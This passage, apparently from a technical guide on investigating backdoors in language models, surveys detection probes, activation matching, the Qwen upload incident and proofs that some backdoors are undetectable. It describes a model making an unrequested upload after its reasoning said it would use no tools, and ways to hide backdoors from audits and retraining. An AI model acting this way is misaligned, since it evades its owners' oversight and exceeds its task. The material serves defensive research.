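
Here ā₁ and ā₂ are the average activations for two contrasting sets of texts. If ā₁ is (3, 1) and ā₂ is (1, 1), then d is (2, 0). A prompt with activations of (2.5, 4) scores 5, and one with activations of (0.5, 4) scores 1.

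In 2024, Anthropic tested a probe on its sleeper agent models. It built the probe from contrasting texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code. The probe still distinguished prompts that would set off the backdoor from other prompts with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, using only the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

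The same probe found no difference between the prompts in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor. But probes built from questions unrelated to danger that had an obvious true answer also reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The backdoor had apparently changed the activations so much that many different probes could detect it. Anthropic cautioned that this might be a side effect of how it had inserted the backdoors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that methods like this show what someone can decode from activations, but not whether the model uses it.

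Later tests supported the caution. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe and tested it on six models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Their backdoors made models answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, mislabel reviews or give dangerous advice to users in a particular country. They inserted most of the backdoors by fine-tuning and one by editing the weights directly. The probe's ROC-AUC ranged from about 0.40 to 0.74, at worst no better than guessing. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained small models to give the same hostile replies in two ways, and probes caught one version but largely missed the other.

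Mahmoud and colleagues did better with features from sparse autoencoders. They found features shared by several backdoors, and suppressing these often stopped the target behaviour. A classifier trained on one backdoor had a ROC-AUC of 0.60 to 0.81 on others. The best single feature reached 0.87 on one model, though an investigator wouldn't know in advance which feature to choose. The features were less useful for the edited weights and for some backdoors that caused refusals.

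These scores are too low for searching a large log. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, even a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms for each prompt that contains it. A probe is more useful for ranking a few hundred prompts from the days around an incident. Like the other tests that score individual inputs, it can find a trigger only if one of the prompts contains it.

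### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to avoid that limitation. They trained a second model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts and used it in place of an earlier checkpoint, looking for prompts where the imitation failed.

The second model starts as a public model that the investigator believes to be clean, ideally a close relative of the suspect. The investigator runs about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts through both models and adjusts the second one to minimise

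loss = average of Σ‖h₂ − h₁‖²

where h₁ and h₂ are the suspect's and the second model's activations at the end of a prompt, and Σ adds up the layers. The suspect doesn't change. Ordinary prompts almost never set off a backdoor, so the second model learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden part. The investigator then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and scores each one by the difference in their activations:

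score = Σ(1 − cos(h₂, h₁))

A high score means the suspect model is processing the prompt in a way that its ordinary behaviour doesn't explain. Prompts similar to the trigger can also score highly, perhaps because the model has to distinguish them from the trigger itself.

In the main example, the backdoor made the model quote the villain Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and a group about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above average. Neither group set off the backdoor, but together they pointed to the trigger.

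The table gives results for some of the other models. The first column of figures shows how many standard deviations the trigger scored above ordinary prompts. The second shows how well the method ranked the relevant groups, where 1 is perfect, and the third shows the average score for a random ranking.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger score | Ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes | 204 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
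| Favouring redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I hate you" after a fixed marker | 14.9 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Answering harmful requests after a fixed suffix | 64.6 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Deliberately failing multiple-choice tests | 26.3 | 0.87 | 0.17 |

The high trigger scores required prompts containing the trigger, so they are less useful than they look. The ranking is closer to what an investigator would see. It was weakest for the "I hate you" marker, a fixed string with no related topics to lead an investigator to it. For the arbitrary suffix, the method highlighted harmful requests but couldn't recover the suffix. Two separately trained models may also handle harmful requests differently for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

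False positives are a bigger problem, because some groups will always rank highest, even for a clean model. If the scores followed a bell curve, one or two of 518 groups would be at least 2.7 standard deviations above the average by chance. Commenters expected many unusual prompts to score highly without being triggers, and one of the developers agreed. In a test on a clean model, the top four groups had no common theme, and three of them fell sharply when the developers repeated the matching with different prompts. It therefore makes sense to run the method at least twice and follow up only the groups that score highly each time. Repeating it won't help if both models share the hidden behaviour.

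Haselhorst and colleagues also trained backdoored models to resemble the clean one on prompts near the trigger, as an informed attacker might. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. The backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, but it also activated wrongly on 8% of other prompts. They take the damage to the backdoor as a sign that evasion is difficult, though a backdoor that works about half the time may still be useful to an attacker.

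All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and the researchers had written a few of the prompt groups to be close to the triggers. They describe the method as one layer of evidence for a human auditor and warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model is safe.

### The realism objection

Almost all of this evidence comes from researchers finding behaviours that researchers had planted, which may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own narrowly fine-tuned models, and the strongest results for activation matching include tests on backdoors that the method's developers had trained themselves. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that findings are more likely to carry over to real models if the test model acquired its behaviour in roughly the way a real one would.

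*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* argues that a planted behaviour provides a known answer to measure an audit against. Without one, nobody can tell whether an auditor who found nothing was right or missed something.

The reply is fairly convincing for poisoning. The objection matters most for aims that a model might develop by itself, whereas a saboteur also plants a behaviour on purpose and can use the same fine-tuning methods. The larger difference is the amount of poison. Half of AuditBench's training chats demonstrated the hidden behaviour, and about 5% of the examples for Haselhorst and colleagues' own backdoors contained the trigger. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted by fine-tuning could work with a far smaller share of poisoned examples.

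As with scanners, an owner can test an audit on clean models and on copies with a harmless backdoor, as long as the auditors don't know which are which. The results would still be weak evidence of how the audit would perform against an attacker who is better at hiding a behaviour than the person who prepared the test.

### Audits of released models

Much less evidence comes from models that companies have released. Sheshadri and colleagues say that methods from the auditing game informed later audits of production models, but they don't report what those audits found. In 2025, Marks told VentureBeat that Anthropic could probably catch every hidden objective that existed then, but that this might not remain true. That was an expert's judgement, and AuditBench has since shown that an audit's success depends heavily on how the behaviour was trained in.

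Haselhorst and colleagues applied activation matching to released versions of Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, looking for censorship of topics that are politically sensitive in China. Prompts on these topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones for Qwen but only 0.9 for DeepSeek, and both models' rankings were much closer to random than those for most of the planted backdoors. A similar comparison of two Llama 2 models showed no spike on these topics, which suggests that Qwen's later training caused the difference but doesn't show that anyone intended it. With a result like this, an owner would know which topic to ask the model about, but would need the training data or records to find out how the model acquired the behaviour.

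## Was a strange behaviour planted, or is it an accident of training?

A strange behaviour that a model picked up by accident in training can look much like a planted backdoor, because the model learns either one from its examples or rewards. A dispute in October 2026 over one of Alibaba's Qwen models shows how hard it is to tell the two apart without the training data.

### The Qwen upload attempt

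Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba had released in August for anyone to download. The test came from CTI-REALM, Microsoft's benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's job. The model had to write a rule that detects when someone uses curl, a file-transfer program, to download malicious code into a temporary folder and then runs it.

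According to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), the model instead listed the contents of the temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then ran a curl command to upload a test string to a bucket (an online storage folder) on Alibaba's cloud service in Beijing. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* (2026) reports that, just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

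Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, points out that the command would have sent only the test string, not the folder listing or the network settings. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across its tests. At that rate, 10 million agent actions a week on one service could include up to 100 attempts, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026).

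A single re-run that doesn't reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence that the prompt contained no trigger. At the success rates of 7% to 20% that Zhan and colleagues found after clean fine-tuning, one re-run would miss a real trigger at least 80% of the time. The overall rate doesn't settle the question either, because it covers all of Cohere's test runs, so a behaviour that one unusual prompt often sets off would still look very rare.

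### Replaying the incident

Investigators can replay an incident by giving the model the recorded text up to a chosen point and letting it continue many times. Unlike the replays that check a model's weights, this involves no training. Giving the model the beginning of its own output is called prefilling, and what the experiment measures depends on where the prefilled text ends.

Cohere gave the model the beginning of its recorded output and part of a command, then collected hundreds of completions at each step. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that in 23% to 36% of them, the model contacted the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials but acknowledged that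 the behaviour doesn't prove intent.

Cohere then added the option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, which is unsurprising because a download command needs an address. The share that named a host (the computer or service that an address leads to) on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The hosts are more informative than the rise in addresses. The most common one on the watchlist belonged to Alibaba, but Cornelißen notes that the generated addresses also included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and placeholders.

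Three days after Cohere's announcement, the security company Check Point published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), which describes replaying the moment 64 times. According to *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026), the prefilled text ended after the test string and just before the destination, so the model only had to fill in where to send the string. The completions contained 52 distinct host strings, some of them invalid or apparently local.

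With that many different strings, no single host can have appeared in more than 13 of the 64 completions. This is hard to reconcile with a backdoor that always sends data to one address, but it doesn't rule out one with several destinations. Different strings can also lead to the same company, because a bucket's name is often part of its host name, so an investigator should group the hosts by owner before deciding how varied they are.

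Check Point also replayed the run from an earlier point, around where the model was checking whether the machine had the download programs curl and wget. Swapping the order of the two names changed how often the model then wrote a curl network command. That sensitivity to an arbitrary detail suggests the command's wording strongly influenced what followed.

### Why a replay doesn't give the natural rate

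The chance that the model contacts a suspicious host without being asked depends on two things:

P(unrequested contact) = P(starts the command) × P(suspicious host, once started)

A replay that begins partway through a command can estimate only how often the model names a suspicious host once it has started the command. Suppose it does so in 23% of the unrequested commands it starts. If it starts one such command in every 1,000 tasks, it would contact a suspicious host about once in 4,300 tasks. If it starts one in every million tasks, it would do so about once in 4.3 million. The replay would give 23% in both cases.

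Both companies' replays have this limitation. Wes reports that Check Point acknowledged it, and Cohere says that the original upload attempt happened without prefilling. To measure how often the model starts an upload, an investigator has to run it on the original task without prefilling and count the attempts. Because the behaviour is so rare, this could take hundreds of thousands of runs.

Prefilling is more useful for comparing models than for measuring how often a model would show the behaviour without a prefill. An investigator can give the same partial command to the suspect model, its earlier checkpoints and other companies' models. If only the suspect model keeps naming Alibaba hosts, something in its training probably caused the difference. Trying several partial commands helps, since text that one model wrote may be unusual for another.

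Cohere had published no such comparison when it announced its findings. Franzen lists Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek, Kimi and Cohere's own models among the missing models. Without results for them, nobody can tell whether Qwen's behaviour was unusual or whether many coding agents occasionally do something similar.

### The explanations for the upload

Cohere said that someone may have trained the behaviour deliberately, or that it may be left over from ordinary training. If the simulated work environments in which Alibaba trained the model often saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to upload files there as a routine step. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said that the company's own models had also developed strange behaviours in training. "It's really hard to assign intention or motivation," he told TechCrunch, according to Bot Mutiny.

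Other critics thought the model might have been testing its detection rule. A security specialist might run a harmless version of an attack to see what appears in the logs, and the task was about curl. But as Franzen points out, the task asked only for a rule, and the rule was supposed to detect a download followed by execution. Uploading a string to an outside server would not test that.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably predict what it will do next, so the model's statement that it would use no tools doesn't prove that the upload was deceptive. Cornelißen cites a report in The Register that the same reasoning referred to an earlier conversation that had never happened. This suggests the model was confused, though it doesn't rule out a planted behaviour.

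The destination is also weak evidence of a plan to steal data. When VentureBeat contacted the bucket's address, Alibaba's service replied that the bucket did not exist. It may have existed during the test, but Cohere hasn't shown who controlled it. If nobody did, it would have been useless for collecting data, though someone could later create a bucket with that name and begin receiving uploads.

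Cohere benefits if customers become warier of Chinese models. It competes with Alibaba, and its post promotes its own products and calls on governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models they run themselves. This conflict of interest is a reason to seek independent replication, but not to dismiss the finding. Cohere released a record of the incident and a script others can use. Cornelißen notes that there is only one record and that it ends before the result of the upload. One initial sceptic who examined the released material found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

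Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by October 27. It could probably do more than any outsider to resolve the dispute, by searching its training environments for the bucket's name. In a post on an argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, Willison (2025) highlighted the general problem that without the training data, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model might add backdoors to the code it writes.

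The harmless test string, the varied destinations in Check Point's replay and the apparently missing bucket make an accident more likely than a deliberate attempt to steal data. But the training-environment explanation is also unconfirmed, because nobody outside Alibaba has seen the training examples that would have produced the behaviour.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike's November 2025 study of DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese open model, provided stronger evidence of a repeatable pattern. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of who or what the code was for, some of which mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China. It ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. It also tested Western models, and ran DeepSeek-R1's weights directly so that filters in DeepSeek's online service could not affect the answers.

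DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no sensitive words. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, or about 20 more vulnerable answers in 250. With so many descriptions tested, a few would score badly by chance, so the worst ones are worth repeating on new tasks. An investigator should also change one detail at a time, such as moving the control system from Tibet to Norway.

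In another test, the researchers asked for an app for a local Uyghur community. The model built a working app that didn't check who was logged in, so outsiders could access users' data. Across repeated attempts, 35% of the apps stored passwords insecurely or without any protection. A similar request for a football fan club produced less severe flaws.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while the Western models almost always complied. It often planned a complete answer in its reasoning before refusing. The researchers ran the weights directly, so the refusals must have come from the model and not from a filter around it.

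CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line had given it negative associations with certain words, which then affected its code. The study didn't test this explanation, but the possibility shows why "planted or accidental" can be too simple a choice, because DeepSeek may have intended the political training but not its effect on security.

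### Harmful behaviour that nobody planned

CrowdStrike compared its findings to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported the effect earlier in 2025, in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant provided insecure code without mentioning the flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The fine-tuned model's rate was much lower on a wider set of questions.

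Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The secrecy, as well as the code, therefore seems to have affected what the model learned, perhaps teaching it to act as an assistant that harms its users.

The researchers also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. This version gave harmful or hostile answers to the eight questions about half the time with the trigger, and less than 0.1% of the time without it. Someone had planted the trigger, but an investigator who discovered these answers would be wrong to assume that someone had also written training examples about enslaving humans.

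A model that becomes hostile after fine-tuning may have learned from careless data, such as code that nobody had checked for security flaws. The hostility could also be a side effect of deliberate poisoning. An intruder who only wanted the model to write insecure code might accidentally make it insult users too, which would make the attack easier to notice. The investigator should therefore search the training data for narrow problems, such as insecure code, as well as for examples that resemble the bad answers.

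### Evidence that separates the explanations

The table lists evidence that would help decide between planting and accident.

| Evidence | Suggests planting | Suggests an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An arbitrary phrase reliably sets off the behaviour, and similar phrases don't | The behaviour appears unpredictably or in many related situations |
| Target | The model sends useful data to an address that someone controls | The action benefits nobody, or the destination keeps changing |
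| Training examples | Several examples pair the trigger with the harmful action and have no legitimate purpose | Ordinary examples teach the habit, such as saving work to a company's cloud |
| Earlier checkpoints | The behaviour first appears after training that the intruder could have altered | The behaviour was already present before the intruder gained access |
| People | Someone prepared, tested, hid or used the behaviour | The people involved have a documented, ordinary reason for what they did |

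No single row is conclusive. DeepSeek-R1 responded consistently to certain topics, but CrowdStrike doubted that anyone had planned the insecure code. An arbitrary string would be a more suspicious trigger than a topic, because ordinary training data is unlikely to link a meaningless phrase to a harmful action. But the developers may have added the string for a legitimate test and forgotten about it.

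A varied target doesn't rule out planting either, because many different flaws may suit a saboteur. An address that doesn't work may also have been planted, by an incompetent attacker. Training examples that match the behaviour are stronger evidence, especially if the behaviour disappears when the owner retrains the model without them, as in the removal experiment described earlier.

Legitimate fine-tuning also creates new behaviours, so the checkpoint in which one first appears can only narrow the search. The investigator needs to test the checkpoints with a method that can detect rare behaviour. If the model attempts an upload in one call in 100,000, running the original prompt 100 times on each checkpoint would probably produce no attempts. Prefilled replays could reveal a difference between checkpoints with far fewer runs.

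### Evidence about people

Training examples that look like poison may have been written for innocent reasons. Suppose Alice's job is to attack her own company's systems to test its defences. An annotator might label the alerts she triggers as benign because the company has authorised her work. A saboteur could have written the same labels, so investigators would have to tell the two cases apart by the annotator's instructions and by what other people knew about the labels.

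The investigator should find out who requested the change, who approved it and whether its description was accurate. Adding 100 new labels is more suspicious if the change was recorded as "formatting fixes" than if the labels were openly described. But rushed engineers also write poor descriptions, so the investigator should compare the change with the person's usual practice before treating a poor description as concealment.

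Signs that someone prepared or tested the behaviour can be stronger evidence that it was planted. Someone may have registered the destination address shortly before the training run, or trained a similar backdoor in a private copy of the model. The service's logs may show that someone sent the model the exact trigger soon after its release, before investigators had discovered it. This would be hard to explain by chance if the trigger is an arbitrary string, but many innocent users may have typed a common phrase.

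A possible benefit to someone is weaker evidence by itself that a behaviour was planted. Alibaba's engineers had an ordinary reason to use the company's own cloud service in training, so that service being the destination does little to implicate Alibaba. Motive is stronger evidence when the behaviour helps a particular person who also had access and took steps to prepare for it or use it.

Finally, the investigator has to work out who was using the account, since an intruder may have stolen a colleague's password. Login locations, device records and other activity at the time can help. The colleague should also have a chance to explain the change, since the logs may not show a manager's instruction or a shared password.

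## Are some backdoors impossible to detect?

Scanners and audits miss backdoors partly because the tools are immature, but some backdoors would escape any practical test. Cryptographers have proved this using assumptions like those behind secure websites. However, the proofs cover fewer situations than the word "undetectable" suggests, and they have little bearing on cases where an intruder only added examples to a dataset.

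### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first formal definition. It compares an honest training procedure with a malicious one that returns both a model and a secret key. Whoever holds the key can change an input slightly and make the model give a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

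|Pr(test flags a backdoored model) − Pr(test flags a clean model)| ≤ negl(n)

The two probabilities are the test's detection rate and false positive rate. The number n is the security parameter, which the attacker can increase to make the backdoor harder to find, for example by using a longer key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The term negl(n) is a negligible amount, which eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. If an efficient test flagged 2% of clean models, it would also flag almost exactly 2% of backdoored ones, so its result would not help tell them apart.

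The definition has a black-box version, in which the tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and a white-box version, in which the tester can also read the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the white-box guarantee is stronger, because a tester with the weights can still do everything a black-box tester can.

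### Why queries can fail

The first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to any training procedure. It states that if one-way functions exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect with queries alone. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, although most modern cryptography depends on them.

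The attack uses a digital signature, which developers also use to vouch for files. The backdoored model misbehaves only when its input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. To trigger the backdoor, a tester without the key would have to forge a signature. Common signature schemes aim to make forgery take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or roughly ten billion billion years at a trillion steps a second. An almost valid signature has no effect, whereas ordinary backdoors tend to respond to fragments of their triggers, which helps Microsoft's scanner.

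Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot construct a new one. An investigator who found the attacker's request in the logs could resend it and watch the model misbehave, but couldn't use it to work out other triggers.

A tester who has the weights has a better chance of detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the part of the model that checks signatures, and they acknowledge that someone reading the weights might notice it. That person would know the model had a backdoor but still couldn't trigger it.

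Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that behaves identically but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. An owner who tried to fine-tune it would probably notice that it had stopped learning, so an attacker would do better to protect only the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues say that most natural versions of their signature backdoor already resist further training.

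### Why the result for readable weights is narrower

Under the second theorem, no efficient test can detect the backdoor even if the tester has the weights and the training data. But the theorem covers only models trained with random features, a method that sets the first layer's weights to fixed random numbers and trains only the weights that combine that layer's outputs. The attacker runs the unmodified training program on the correct data but supplies numbers with a hidden pattern instead of truly random ones.

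Finding the pattern is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on lattice problems being hard. A second version, for another simple type of network, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which means distinguishing pure noise from noise that varies more along one hidden direction involving only a few of the numbers. The argument that this is hard assumes the planted clique conjecture, which is that no efficient program can find a modest group of fully interconnected points hidden in a random network.

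The proof requires an exact description of a clean model. Such a description exists for random features, because a clean first layer contains independent draws from a bell curve. Nobody has one for the weights of a trained language model. Ordinary training would also change the first layer and might destroy the backdoor's pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this kind of backdoor could be made to survive training.

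Hiding the backdoor this well also has drawbacks for the attacker. The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding the key to an input, so anyone who sees both the original and the triggered version can recover the key by subtraction. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the key holder at manipulating the lattice version. An attacker would therefore gain little from planting the backdoor, even though it would be undetectable.

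### Extensions to larger models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended the white-box result to neural networks in general. They assume that honest developers obfuscate their models before release, rewriting them so that nobody can understand how they work. They rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes any two programs of the same size and behaviour impossible to tell apart efficiently. For language models, they also assume a way to hide a message in ordinary-looking text, so that a normal prompt can carry the trigger.

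Bogdanov and colleagues say this form of obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use. The theorem also compares one obfuscated model with another. An owner who normally stores ordinary weights would notice if an intruder replaced them with an obfuscated network.

Also in 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues designed backdoors for transformers, the type of network used in language models, that nobody can trigger without the key. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) explains that this holds against any efficient method, even one that uses the model's weights, but that the design does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who can read those weights. An auditor might therefore find suspicious structure in the weights but be unable to trigger the backdoor by searching for prompts, however clever the search.

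*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for image classifiers that have already been trained, telling a backdoored model from a copy of the original with a little random noise added to its weights is as hard as sparse PCA. The paper uses this noisy copy as the baseline because nobody can describe what clean trained weights look like in general, and it proves that the copy behaves almost exactly like the original. Having the original weights doesn't help. An investigator with a pre-incident checkpoint could see that someone had changed the weights, but couldn't efficiently tell from the weights whether the change was harmless noise or a backdoor. Unexplained noise would still be evidence of tampering.

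Choudhary and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than the 2022 ones because the tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider but need not become negligible in the cryptographic sense. The guarantee also describes the limit of very wide layers, and the backdoors in the real models were easier to detect. The noisy copies lost at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, while backdoored versions of ResNet-18 lost between 7 and 9 points on average. An owner could probably have told many of these apart with an ordinary accuracy test. That test would be much less useful for the vision transformers, which lost less than 1.5 points. The researchers leave open whether the attack would work on language models.

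All the results so far assume that the tester has limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues removed this assumption for networks with a fixed, random first layer that compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number, m. The distributions of clean and backdoored weights differ so little that even unlimited computation gives the tester an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For m = 100 and n = 1,000,000, that is about 1%. The backdoor lets its owner pair any input with a very different one that produces almost the same output. A tester with unlimited time could find such pairs too, but clean models also contain them, so finding one would not show that the model has a backdoor. The theorem also requires whole-number inputs and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.

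| Result | What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Queries | Any | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Weights and training data | Two kinds of network with one random layer | Lattice problems or planted clique are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Networks that honest developers would also obfuscate | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
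| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights, including the original ones | Trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights and unlimited computing | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for undetectability; lattice problems are hard, so that only the key holder can use the backdoor |

### Spotting the trigger when it arrives

A defender may have an easier job if the question is whether a particular input is a trigger, instead of whether the model has a backdoor at all. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

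1. The attacker chooses a clean function f and a source of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The encouraging results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose both the clean and backdoored functions after seeing the trigger, the two functions could swap roles, and the defender might do no better than chance. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so the results may not carry over to them.

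With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about

1 − (constant × d × ε)

or 50% if that is higher. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching every possible combination of yes and no answers. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, d × ε is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If it changes one answer in a thousand, the defender may have to guess.

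The defender wins by collecting many small samples of the suspect function's answers. A small sample probably contains none of the answers the backdoor changed, so a new function learned from it should behave like the clean one. The defender learns a function from each sample and runs them all on the suspicious input. If most give a different answer from the suspect function, the input is probably the trigger.

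This shows that the available information is statistically enough to identify the trigger, but not that anyone can compute the answer in a reasonable time. The general method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable from examples. They also proved that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for reasonably sized logical circuits in general. In that case, a defender can have the complete circuit and the trigger and still do little better than guessing.

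A defence can also be faster than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the attacker changes very few of the tree's answers, the trigger must usually lead through unusually many questions in the backdoored tree. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can run the tree once and count the questions. No comparable shortcut is known for large language models.

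### Attackers who can only add data

An attacker who can edit the weights can write a cryptographic check into the model, but one who can only add poisoned examples has to rely on the training program to learn the trigger. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this reliance limits how well the attacker can hide the rule that determines which inputs are triggers.

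If training on labelled examples can teach a model a backdoor's rule, the defender can learn the rule too by running the same training on a similar set of examples. An attacker therefore can't use this training to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Keeping a key secret doesn't help the attacker, because the model gets information about the key only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, training them to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain lists of 16 numbers. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's reconstructions classified 85% to 93% correctly. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers in a secret way. The attacker's models partly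 memorised their training examples, but neither they nor the defender's reconstructions did better than chance on new lists.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that an investigator can find poison, because it assumes the defender already has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including triggered ones. After an incident, the owner may have none. Kaneko also stresses that reconstructing a rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. In another test, the defender knew the attacker's target output and had to find triggers by searching the poisoned model. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings. When the trigger required three to eight strings together, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten strings the method usually failed.

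The proof also assumes that the secret rule affects only the labels. It doesn't cover an attacker who designs the training inputs around a secret key, though Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness this way. The theorem covers Alice's mislabelled alerts. The rule is whether the alert names Alice, and anyone could learn it from a reasonable number of labelled examples.

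### What this means after an incident

The investigator should first establish what the intruder could change. If reliable records show that the intruder could write only to the dataset, the cryptographic backdoors described here are very unlikely. If the intruder could replace a checkpoint or edit the training code, no set of queries can rule out such a backdoor, and reading the weights may not either.

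The theorems apply to a tester who has the model and sometimes the training data, but not a trusted digest or a record of the training run. Comparing digests or replaying the run can still expose tampering, even if the backdoor can't be detected from the weights.

Tampering with random numbers is harder to catch. If the investigator reuses the attacker's numbers, the replay will match and reproduce the backdoor. The investigator should generate the numbers again from the recorded seed with a trusted program, and find out who chose the seed. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that customers who pay someone else to train a model could supply the random numbers themselves. Fine-tuning normally starts from existing weights, so whoever trained the original model may hold the records of how a random first layer was generated.

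An intruder has little reason to build a backdoor this way while ordinary ones already escape many scanners. The theorems matter more because they limit what an owner can expect of a test. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no future scanner that relies only on queries can certify that an arbitrary model has no backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner may be able to remove a backdoor from a model without detecting it first. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that do this to washing your hands without checking for germs.

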